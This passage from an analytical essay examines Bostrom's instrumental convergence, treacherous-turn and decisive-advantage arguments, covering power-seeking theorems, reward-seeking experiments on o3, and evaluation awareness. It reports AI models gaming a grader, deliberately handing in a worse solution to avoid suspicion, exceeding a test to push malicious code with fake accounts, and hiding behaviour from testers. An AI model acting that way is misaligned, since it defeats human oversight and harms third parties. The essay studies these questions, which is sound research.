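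Better technology also has drawbacks. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have been right, given what they wanted, since the looms threatened their livelihoods. Even an agent in control of the whole world might not develop a technology because the agent has no use for it, finds it too expensive, has promised not to build it, or fears that rebels would use it against the government.

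The last item, resources, matters most for the argument about catastrophe. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would stop acquiring resources once it had enough. With advanced technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and launching one self-copying space probe could start the settlement of much of the universe. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them, becoming slightly surer each time that there were 32. This holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and gives up nothing that matters to it by using the resources. Agents that can't gather resources easily may not find more of them worth the effort.

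Rivals complicate this argument. An agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything within reach, and one that only suspects it has powerful competitors must consider how they would respond. Bostrom admits that these considerations may be "important qualifications" and that nobody fully understands them. His case is therefore strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, which may never exist.

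### Two doors

We can quantify the thesis with a small example. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and the one it takes locks behind it. Door A leads to a single end state, while door B leads to three, from which the agent can choose. Since we know nothing about the agent's goals, we assign each of the four states a random value, independently and from the same range.

The best of the four is equally likely to be any of them. Three are behind door B, so

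P(agent prefers door B) = 3/4 = 75 percent.

With 99 states behind door B, the figure would be 99 percent. An agent can choose door B without valuing it for its own sake, and two agents that choose it may want opposite things. The core of instrumental convergence is that money, technology and survival are useful to agents with different goals because they leave more options available.

The 75 percent depends on how the example is set up, and small changes can undo it.

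- Cost: let the values range evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose that opening door B costs the agent 0.25. The chance that it prefers B falls to 50 percent. If the cost is 0.5, the chance is 27 percent.
- Similarity: suppose the three states behind door B are so alike that the agent values them equally. They then count as one state, and the chance is again 50 percent.
- Design: suppose the builders want an agent that prefers the state behind door A and succeed 90 percent of the time, while every failure produces an agent with random values. The chance that the agent prefers B is 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent.

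The change in design makes the most difference because, when goals are no longer random, the number of states behind each door matters much less than what the builders intended and how often they fail to achieve it. The example also gives no reason to think door B is dangerous to anyone. Concluding that a preference for keeping options open leads to catastrophe requires the further premise that the agent can keep its options open only at humanity's expense.

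### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove something like the 75 percent result for much more general situations. David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines two of the best-known attempts.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

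Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward schemes the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well you could expect an agent to do from a given position without knowing what it wants. The doors illustrate this without discounting. If values range evenly from 0 to 1, the state behind door A averages 0.5, while the best of the three behind door B averages 0.75.

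Turner's team took any set of rewards and considered every way of shuffling them among the states, without assuming that rewards were random. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four states behind the doors, there are 24 possible arrangements, and in 18 of them the top reward is behind door B. They proved in general that if one action leads to everything another leads to, or to a relabeled copy of it, plus more, then most shuffles favor the action with more options. The proof requires that the agent can't get to either set of states by a third route. Being shut down is usually a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favor staying on. From this they conjectured that the best strategies for agents that care about the distant future tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of others.

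Thorstad doesn't dispute the theorems, but he argues that a forecast of catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can do both without taking over anything. An agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut itself down.

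Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore the designers. A result about most shuffles of the rewards helps predict what a real machine will do only if its designers might easily have ended up with one of the shuffled versions. People rarely write gibberish, even though most ways of rearranging the letters in a sentence produce it. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved, and that it still concerns most settings rather than the ones developers choose.

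Thorstad's cleverest objection replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep, and it can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favor going there over staying in the outside world. If defenders accept this, developers could easily remove the danger by offering every machine a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad argues that they would then be giving up the state-counting method they used to conclude that agents would avoid shutdown.

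The second reply seems right, and defenders give up less by accepting it than Thorstad suggests. Identical states behind door B count as one, so a vast Dreamland might count for little more than a single shutdown state. An agent that stays on in the real world can still bring about very different futures, and defenders could base the argument for staying on on those differences. But they would then have to say how agents' values vary from one future to another. That is an assumption about the agents' goals, which Turner's theorems were supposed not to need.

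Thorstad also examines an older model, from 2015, in which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagine a universe divided into regions and an agent that moves resources among them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever this helps it elsewhere. If it does care, up to some limit c, it will still take the region's resources when it can gain more than c by using them elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little about their welfare. He adds that the designers could simply tell the agent to give great weight to the region where people live, and resources would then flow toward humanity.

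That last point is weaker than it looks. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, each region holds a store of bits, and the agent wants as many of them as possible set to 1. Even when it gives great weight to the human region, it sets many of the bits there to 1 and burns the rest for energy, because its goal takes no account of what the inhabitants prefer. Still, the harm in this example comes from the agent's particular goal, and the theorems give no reason to expect real designers to choose one like it.

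Thorstad has two further complaints about the agents in these models. The agents are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet the models represent them with simple methods that most psychologists consider inadequate for human thought. The agents also have no morality, although existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. A defender can answer the second complaint with the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis implies only that an amoral superintelligence is possible, and Thorstad is asking why anyone should expect one.

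### Gallow's random agents

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence has random desires and asks how much of Bostrom's list would follow. He represents an agent's desires by giving a number to every way the world could turn out. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to have a high number, that high and low numbers are equally likely, and that each outcome's number is independent of the others.

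On these assumptions, he proves that in any one-off decision a random agent is as likely to prefer the first of any two options as the second. Where there are three or more options, or several decisions in a row, he finds three tendencies:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are predictable. An act that could lead to many outcomes gets an average of many random values, which is seldom very high, while an act with a certain outcome is more often the best on offer (and more often the worst). In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts that differ in this way have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.
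- It tends to keep its desires. Say it will have to choose between two prizes, and that changing its desires would lead it to take the first. If it keeps them, it can have whichever prize it likes better. That makes three possible outcomes, two of which involve keeping its desires, so if their values all come from the same distribution, the agent will keep its desires two times out of three.
- It tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later, as in the example of the doors.

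Only the second of these is on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He suspects that the preference for predictable results may count against self-improvement, since an agent can't easily foresee what it will do once it is smarter. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

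Gallow separates a preference for choices from a preference for survival by describing a game in which an agent can play Russian roulette or take a safe option. Each time the agent survives a round, it gets the same choice again, but the safe option ends the game. Because roulette can lead to more choices, a random agent will probably play. The logic is sound, but the game is unusual because the safe option ends the agent's choices, whereas outside such games death usually does.

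Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, because for most of the means on the list there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them. This is too strong a verdict on Bostrom, who claimed only that the means are useful in "a wide range of situations". Finding decisions in which a tendency fails doesn't show how often it fails, and Gallow concedes that he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face. His results do count against treating the thesis as true of random agents in general.

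Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, which he posted on a discussion forum in 2023, counts a means as convergent if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. For a series of decisions, the options are whole plans, and Gallow proves that any two plans are equally likely to come out ahead. A reader objected that the thesis is about what agents do first. If one plan goes through door A and three go through door B, any two plans still have even odds against each other, but the best of the four starts with door B 75 percent of the time. On this view, a means is convergent if an agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n *first* actions.

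Gallow had already agreed that if gaining power opens up more choices, more plans begin by gaining power. But he pointed out that such plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader then proposed a case that would avoid both effects. An agent can either change the world in steps of 0.01 or first improve its technology and then take steps of 0.1. It has the same number of moves to choose from either way, and the reader expected nearly all random agents to improve their technology first.

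Whether bigger steps would help depends on an assumption that other readers of the draft had questioned. If the values of different outcomes are independent, as Gallow supposes, bigger steps don't help, because a distant outcome is no more likely to be good than a nearby one. But if similar outcomes have similar values, an agent that can take only small steps can reach only outcomes about as good as its current one, so bigger steps are worth having. The second assumption is more realistic, so the objection seems to succeed. However, it requires giving up purely random goals, and the strength of the tendency then depends on which goals agents really have. One reader went further and argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weigh goals is to look at the ones that training produces.

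### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model trained this way might do what its developers intended because they intended it, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Reward-seeking differs from cheating. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Alexander Meinke (2026), one of the researchers, gives the example of a program that collected reward in a boat game by spinning, without any concept of reward. Conversely, a model that doesn't cheat because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as it should.

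The two motives usually lead to the same behavior, so Højmark's team designed a test to distinguish them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the copies behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader were the cause.

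The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority supposedly favored different styles of code. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader, while their choices between two authorities not involved in grading changed comparatively little.

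There is strong evidence that this run made o3 more attentive to its grader, but it is less certain how far this finding applies to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

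These results would support instrumental convergence if the models sought approval as a means to something else. A model with some other final goal might please the grader so that training wouldn't change that goal, and models with different goals would then behave alike, as Bostrom predicted. But a model might also want approval for its own sake, because training repeatedly rewarded that desire. Højmark and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish between these motives. They also tested other models, including some trained to pursue known targets, but did so to check the method and to see how training models to cheat would affect them. A test of convergence would have to give models different final goals and see whether they all came to seek approval.

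Other researchers have studied how such a tendency could spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, the variety of training tasks, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This could be because a habit that works on only one task earns reward less often when there are more tasks. If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over ten tasks, such a habit can earn reward in about 1,000 of them, but with 1,000 tasks it can do so in only about ten. Reward-seeking, which involves working out what the grader rewards, can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the toy model, it can start out very rare and still dominate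 by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough.

This closely resembles convergence in that one strategy is useful for many purposes. It differs in that the purposes are training tasks rather than final goals, and the strategy spreads because training reinforces it, whether or not the model's reasoning ever identified it as useful. Similarly, dark moths became common in sooty English towns because birds ate the pale ones, which didn't require any moth to recognize the advantage of being dark.

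Selection can also spread useless traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulated learner with a trait that did not affect its reward but tended to accompany good actions. The trait became more common during training, and it became rarer when the researchers made it accompany bad actions instead. Bostrom's thesis gives no reason to expect useless traits to spread, because his agents choose means that serve their goals.

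On present evidence, the 2026 studies fit selection better than instrumental convergence. Selection could still lead to some of the behavior Bostrom feared, because if a model came to have reward as a final goal, controlling the grader would be a good means to it. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that a trained model can do the kind of means-end reasoning Bostrom described, but it is only one case, and his thesis is about what many agents are likely to do.

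## The treacherous turn: what good behaviour can show

People judge an AI mostly by its behavior, so an AI that reasons about how its behavior looks, as Claude Mythos did, can mislead them. Bostrom described an extreme form of this problem in 2014.

Bostrom introduces the treacherous turn with a story, which *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints from chapter 8 of his book. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Then a research group builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out, and catastrophe follows. Bostrom comments that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter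 is more dangerous", but he qualifies even this with "it could be the case that".

This is the treacherous turn, which Bostrom says comes "without warning or provocation". To answer people who would rely on tests, he only needs to show that such a turn is possible.

Bostrom also makes the stronger claim that behaving nicely during tests is a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike. Like survival and acquiring resources, it is a means to many different ends. This amounts to a conditional forecast that if a machine has harmful goals and is clever enough to understand its position, it will probably behave well until it no longer has to.

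### Turns without a plan

In the obvious kind of treacherous turn, a machine behaves well while planning to strike later, but Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. A machine might not care about its own survival if it expects its programmers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It might even malfunction in an interesting way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something valuable and trust the next machine too much. It might also fail hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become.

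In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, and the sponsor grows more pleased as the AI grows more capable. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI had no hostile plan before then, so a search for one would have found nothing, even though its goal was already flawed. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes another route that needs no long-term plot, in which an agent may cooperate while trade serves it best and stop once it can take what it wants by force.

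Good behavior misleads people differently in these cases. A deceiver gives a false impression of what it wants now. The sponsor's AI behaves sincerely, but people wrongly assume that it will behave the same way once it is more capable. A perfect lie detector would therefore expose the deceiver but find no deception in the sponsor's AI.

### From "could pass" to "defeated"

Bostrom's language becomes firmer in his ninth chapter, where he writes that behavioral methods "are defeated" and calls the behavioral approach "unavailing". Neither statement is qualified, although he says in the preface that he chose his qualifiers deliberately. He then moves on to other ways of controlling a superintelligence, such as limiting what it can do or shaping what it wants.

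A bare possibility can't support a claim about how often something happens. Athletes who take banned drugs can pass drug tests, but the tests are still useful if dopers pass less often than clean athletes. If dopers pass half the time, a clean result is decent evidence that an athlete is clean, and if they always pass, it is no evidence. The claim that drug testing has been defeated is about rates, so one example of a doper who passed isn't enough to establish it.

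There are two ways to read Bostrom more charitably. He may mean only that behavioral tests can't provide the near-certainty people would want when a mistake could cause extinction, and the possibility that a deceptive machine would pass is enough to show that. Or he may be relying on his conditional forecast and thinking of a full superintelligence, which would presumably recognize a test and know what the testers hoped to see. In that case deceptive machines would nearly always pass, and testing would be almost worthless. But this second reading assumes that the machine understands its tests and controls its own behavior well enough to pass them. That is plausible for a superintelligence, but much less so for the weaker machines that people will build and test first.

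### What a passed test is worth

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes the dispute more precise. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that an AI is deceptive and an 80 percent chance that it is safe. To keep things simple, suppose that safe AIs always pass. If a deceptive AI passes with probability p, then after a pass

P(deceptive | pass) = (0.20 × p) / (0.20 × p + 0.80).

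| What the AI passes | p | Chance that it is deceptive afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests that deceptive AIs always pass | 100% | 20% |
| Behavioral tests that deceptive AIs pass 95% of the time | 95% | about 19% |
| An internal check that catches half of deceptive AIs | 50% | about 11% |

An internal check here means examining what happens inside the machine rather than how it behaves. The 19 percent comes from 0.19 / 0.99 and the 11 percent from 0.10 / 0.90. Behavioral tests are completely worthless only when deceptive AIs pass as often as safe ones, but they are already nearly worthless when deceptive AIs pass 95 percent of the time.

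How much more tests help depends on whether a deceptive AI that passes one might still fail another. Suppose 20 percent of AIs are deceptive and the rest always pass. If a deceptive AI has a separate 5 percent chance of failing each test, it will pass fifty in a row only about 8 percent of the time, and an AI that passes all fifty has only about a 2 percent chance of being deceptive. But if 5 percent of deceptive AIs fail the first test and the other 95 percent never fail, an AI that passes every test has about a 19 percent chance of being deceptive, whether it has taken one test or fifty. The more similar the tests are, the more likely it is that an AI that recognises one as a test will recognise them all.

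Passing a test can even slightly raise the chance that an AI is deceptive. Suppose that chance is 20 percent before the test. Safe AIs make some mistakes and pass 90 percent of the time, while deceptive ones take more care to look good and pass 95 percent of the time. The chance of deception after a pass is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72), or about 21 percent.

The 20 percent is an input to these sums, so they don't show where it came from. The treacherous turn concerns p, the chance that a deceptive machine passes the tests. Someone who puts the chance of deception at 1 percent and then learns that the tests are worthless should keep that estimate. The idea can take away the reassurance of good behaviour, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate, so anyone who thinks deception likely needs another reason, such as evidence about the goals that training tends to produce.

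### Danaher's comparison with skeptical theism

Danaher argued in 2015 that Bostrom's reply to the testers could have serious drawbacks. He compared it to an argument used in the debate about whether God exists.

Some philosophers argue that pointless suffering is evidence against God. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The deer's pain doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Skeptical theists believe in God and reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is pointless". They argue that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know about are representative of all there are, and that God may have reasons nobody can grasp.

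People who want to test an AI reason in a similar way, from "seems benevolent" to "is benevolent". Bostrom objects that a mind far greater than ours may have long-term plans we can't see. Danaher acknowledges some differences between the two cases but doesn't think they undermine the comparison. God is supposed to be unlimited, whereas a superintelligence would only be very powerful. Skeptical theists explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent good. Believers also think God made the whole world, so everything in it is some evidence of God's intentions, while a machine's conduct in a sandbox is much weaker evidence of its intentions.

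Critics of skeptical theism say that its doubt about whether suffering serves a greater good extends to everyday moral decisions. Suppose a skeptical theist walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding badly. Nearly anyone would free the child and call an ambulance. But a person who can't tell whether the suffering serves some greater good can't tell whether helping would prevent that good. Danaher takes no side on whether skeptical theists can escape this result, and asks whether Bostrom's doubt also extends to other judgments.

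He thinks it may, though only to machines. If a clever AI might hide its abilities, a poor performance doesn't show that an AI is weak. He suggests that, for all anyone could tell, Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a computer that played a television quiz, might already be dangerous and waiting to act. Engineers normally learn what a machine is like by watching it work, and on this view they could no longer do that with AI.

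He leaves someone who believes in the treacherous turn with a choice:

- Treat the result as absurd, and give up or revise the idea. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises don't guarantee another one, and people accept his logic and plan for tomorrow anyway. On this view, the debate has an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that remote possibilities carry far too much weight, and careful testing deserves the trust it has earned.
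- Accept the result, and become more worried than Bostrom is. People really do know very little about how a superintelligence would reason. They should therefore shut down all AI research and hope that no existing machine has already crossed the line.

Danaher wants people on both sides to settle what standard a claim about a superintelligence must meet before they rely on it, but he declines to choose a side himself.

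### Between absurdity and paralysis

The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the paper. Hume's doubt applies equally to all predictions from past experience, even the prediction that the sun will rise. Bostrom gives a specific reason to distrust one kind of evidence: the thing under observation may gain from making a good impression. Similarly, a health inspector can visit restaurants without warning because kitchens are cleaner when the owner expects a visit, without being skeptical about predictions in general.

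The suspicion of Watson doesn't follow either. Before anyone tested it, the chance that a quiz-playing program was secretly a master strategist was tiny, given how IBM had built it and what it was for. If testing provides no evidence, the chance stays tiny. Danaher nearly makes this point in a footnote, where he says that taking existential risk seriously doesn't mean worrying about infinitesimal probabilities, but that a risk of 0.05 or 0.1 may be enough. Someone who accepts the treacherous turn can apply the same threshold and ignore Watson while worrying about a much more capable machine.

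Engineers also have evidence besides a machine's behavior. They know how they trained it, they can compare it with earlier versions that were too simple to understand they were being tested, and they can try to examine its internal workings. Bostrom expected this reply, and writes that a smart enough AI would realize that its programmers might be watching its thoughts and would "adjust its thinking accordingly". He allows that there may be a moment, which he calls the conception of deception, when an AI has thought of deceiving people but hasn't yet hidden the thought, though he adds that it "might move swiftly" to hide it.

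As with outward behavior, the fact that an AI might hide its thoughts from its examiners doesn't show that it would usually succeed. Passing an internal check that half of deceptive AIs can beat still lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 11. To conclude that internal checks are useless too, Bostrom would have to forecast that a deceptive AI will almost always beat them. That may be right for a superintelligence, but he doesn't establish it. A clean result would also give little reassurance about the sponsor's AI, which has nothing to hide until it thinks of its plan.

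Bad behaviour during testing, such as an attack on the testers, is still informative, even if good behaviour shows little.

Danaher still has one good complaint after these replies. He asks whether any amount of evidence would satisfy Bostrom that a machine was safe, and finds no clear answer in the book. The treacherous turn doesn't have to lead to paralysis, but people who rely on it should say how much a clean record or a clean inspection would lower their estimate of the danger. If the answer is "not at all", critics can fairly ask whether anything could count against their view.

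### Models that know about the test

By late 2026, this was a practical problem. AI models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they detect a test.

In March, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits what its developers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

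An incident that summer illustrates the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer. Newer Claude models attacked less often in later tests, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from evaluation awareness.

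If training caused the improvement, the newer models should also behave better when nobody is testing them, but if evaluation awareness caused it, they may not. More good results from the same tests wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict them. This is a small version of Bostrom's problem, although a model doesn't need a long-term plan to behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

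A third possible explanation for good behaviour is that training simply taught the models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers report results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether this has happened. A model trained this way may not be trying to fool anyone, but its score is still a poor guide to anything the tests left out. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control.

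The incident doesn't fit Bostrom's story very well. In his story the machine cooperates more and more until nobody can stop it, but Mythos 5 misbehaved while people could still stop it, and they noticed. This counts a little against the forecast that a machine inclined to do harm will behave well during tests. Bostrom's defenders can answer that Mythos 5 wasn't clever enough to see the need for patience, or that it had no long-term goal to protect. Either may be true. But the answer gets weaker each time they use it for a more capable model, unless they also say how capable a model has to be before they would expect it to hide its intentions.

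The evidence also poses a problem for people who dismiss the treacherous turn, because after 2026 they can't simply treat a model's good behavior in tests as representative of its behavior elsewhere. Some of them say that language models are already general AIs, do what people want, and plainly aren't waiting for a chance to strike. That may be true of most of the models' behavior most of the time.

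### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's case for safety rests on more than good behavior. In its August report, the company argues that hidden misalignment that is both severe and pervasive (affecting the model's behavior generally) is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad results, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. The reply to Danaher calls for this kind of varied evidence. No single kind has to be conclusive, though they support one another less if they share a weakness.

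The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This addresses a worry close to the one about Watson. In 2015, Danaher could suggest that the idea of a machine hiding its abilities might be a sign of a mistake in Bostrom's reasoning. Eleven years later, Anthropic, a leading developer, uses evidence to argue that such hiding is unlikely and continues to build AI, which is neither of the options Danaher described.

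However, the company has become somewhat less confident. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public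 version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

Greater abilities can make a model more dangerous even if its behavior in tests stays the same. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model has a 20 percent chance of having harmful goals and, if it has them, a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent. Now suppose that a later model behaves just as well in every test, but its greater abilities raise the second figure to 50 percent. The chance of catastrophe becomes 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10 percent, which is fifty times higher.

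METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The evidence that a model's abilities are limited also comes partly from tests, which a model could fail on purpose. Anthropic concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. But hiding an ability is probably harder than hiding a goal. A model can conceal a harmful goal until the right moment, but to hide an ability it must underperform whenever that ability would be useful, including in ordinary work. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, so they had many chances to notice what it could do.

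Unlike a record of good behavior, METR's reason for accepting low risk would hold even if all of the good behavior were strategic. It stops holding once a model could do catastrophic damage before anyone could stop it.

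## Decisive strategic advantage: whether one project pulls ahead

Whether anyone could stop a hostile superintelligence depends partly on who else has a superintelligence. If ten companies built superintelligent machines in the same month, each machine would face nine others that were about equally capable, and none could simply take over. But if one company got there years ahead, nobody might be able to resist its machine.

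Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that would allow complete world domination. A project could have such a lead and not use it. If it used the lead to end all serious rivalry, it would create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI, a tyrant or a democratic world government, so a singleton isn't bad by definition.

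### Fast, moderate and slow

Bostrom first asks how long the takeoff would last, and then who would win the race. The takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability, and ends when a machine vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. Its length is a separate question from when the first human-level machine will arrive. Someone could expect that machine to be a century away and still think superintelligence would follow within a weekend.

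- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments would have time to try out policies, train experts and negotiate treaties.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could use the institutions they already had, but they would have little time to build new ones.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand, and might notice nothing until it was too late.

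Bostrom explains the speed with a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Bostrom expects this effort to grow during the takeoff. At first a promising machine attracts money and researchers, and later the machine does much of the work itself. The crossover is the point at which the machine contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next one.

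In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort doubles a machine's ability every 18 months, and the machine gets easier to improve as it grows more capable. After the crossover, when the machine's own growing effort is added to this, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18. The formula gives an infinite result 18 months after the crossover, so it must break down before then, as he acknowledges. The example illustrates one possible course, but it isn't evidence that real machines would follow it, because nobody had measured recalcitrance near human level.

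Bostrom also suggests that a machine might be easy to improve at that stage because there may be plenty of spare computing power to run it on and a lot left for it to read. He imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but so fast that it gets through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

### How likely a quick takeoff is supposed to be

Bostrom assesses the odds of different takeoff speeds twice, in different terms. Early in the chapter, he says he will give reasons for thinking a slow takeoff "improbable" and writes that a takeoff "will likely be explosive". At the end, after giving his reasons, he writes only that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" and that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

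Bostrom does not say in either place that a fast takeoff alone is likely. He groups fast takeoffs with moderate ones, so a takeoff of three years would fit his forecast as well as one of three hours. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a critical review by a computer scientist at New York University, gives a roughly accurate summary of his view: "probably within a few years, quite possibly within hours or minutes".

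The odds that one project gains a decisive lead depend on how fast the takeoff is. Bostrom considers it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. For a moderate takeoff, he writes, "it could easily go either way".

These phrases don't yield a single probability until somebody adds numbers. Suppose the chances of a fast, moderate and slow takeoff are 20, 60 and 20 percent, and the chances of a decisive lead in each are 95, 50 and 5 percent. Then

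P(decisive lead) = 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.50.

If the chances of a fast and a moderate takeoff are instead 50 and 30 percent, the answer rises to about 64 percent. Both sets of numbers fit what Bostrom wrote. He is committed to a substantial chance that one project will pull decisively ahead, but the text doesn't show whether he thinks it more likely than not.

Of the four ideas, this one still comes closest to an ordinary forecast, because Bostrom names a mechanism, gives durations and says what would follow from each. If a machine reached human level and superintelligence was still far off thirty years later, we could observe that the outcome he thought less likely had happened. The forecast is conditional, since it applies only once a machine reaches human level, and he sets no date for that. By contrast, the orthogonality thesis could be true of machines that nobody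 ever builds, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about "many" agents without saying how many.

### What earlier races looked like

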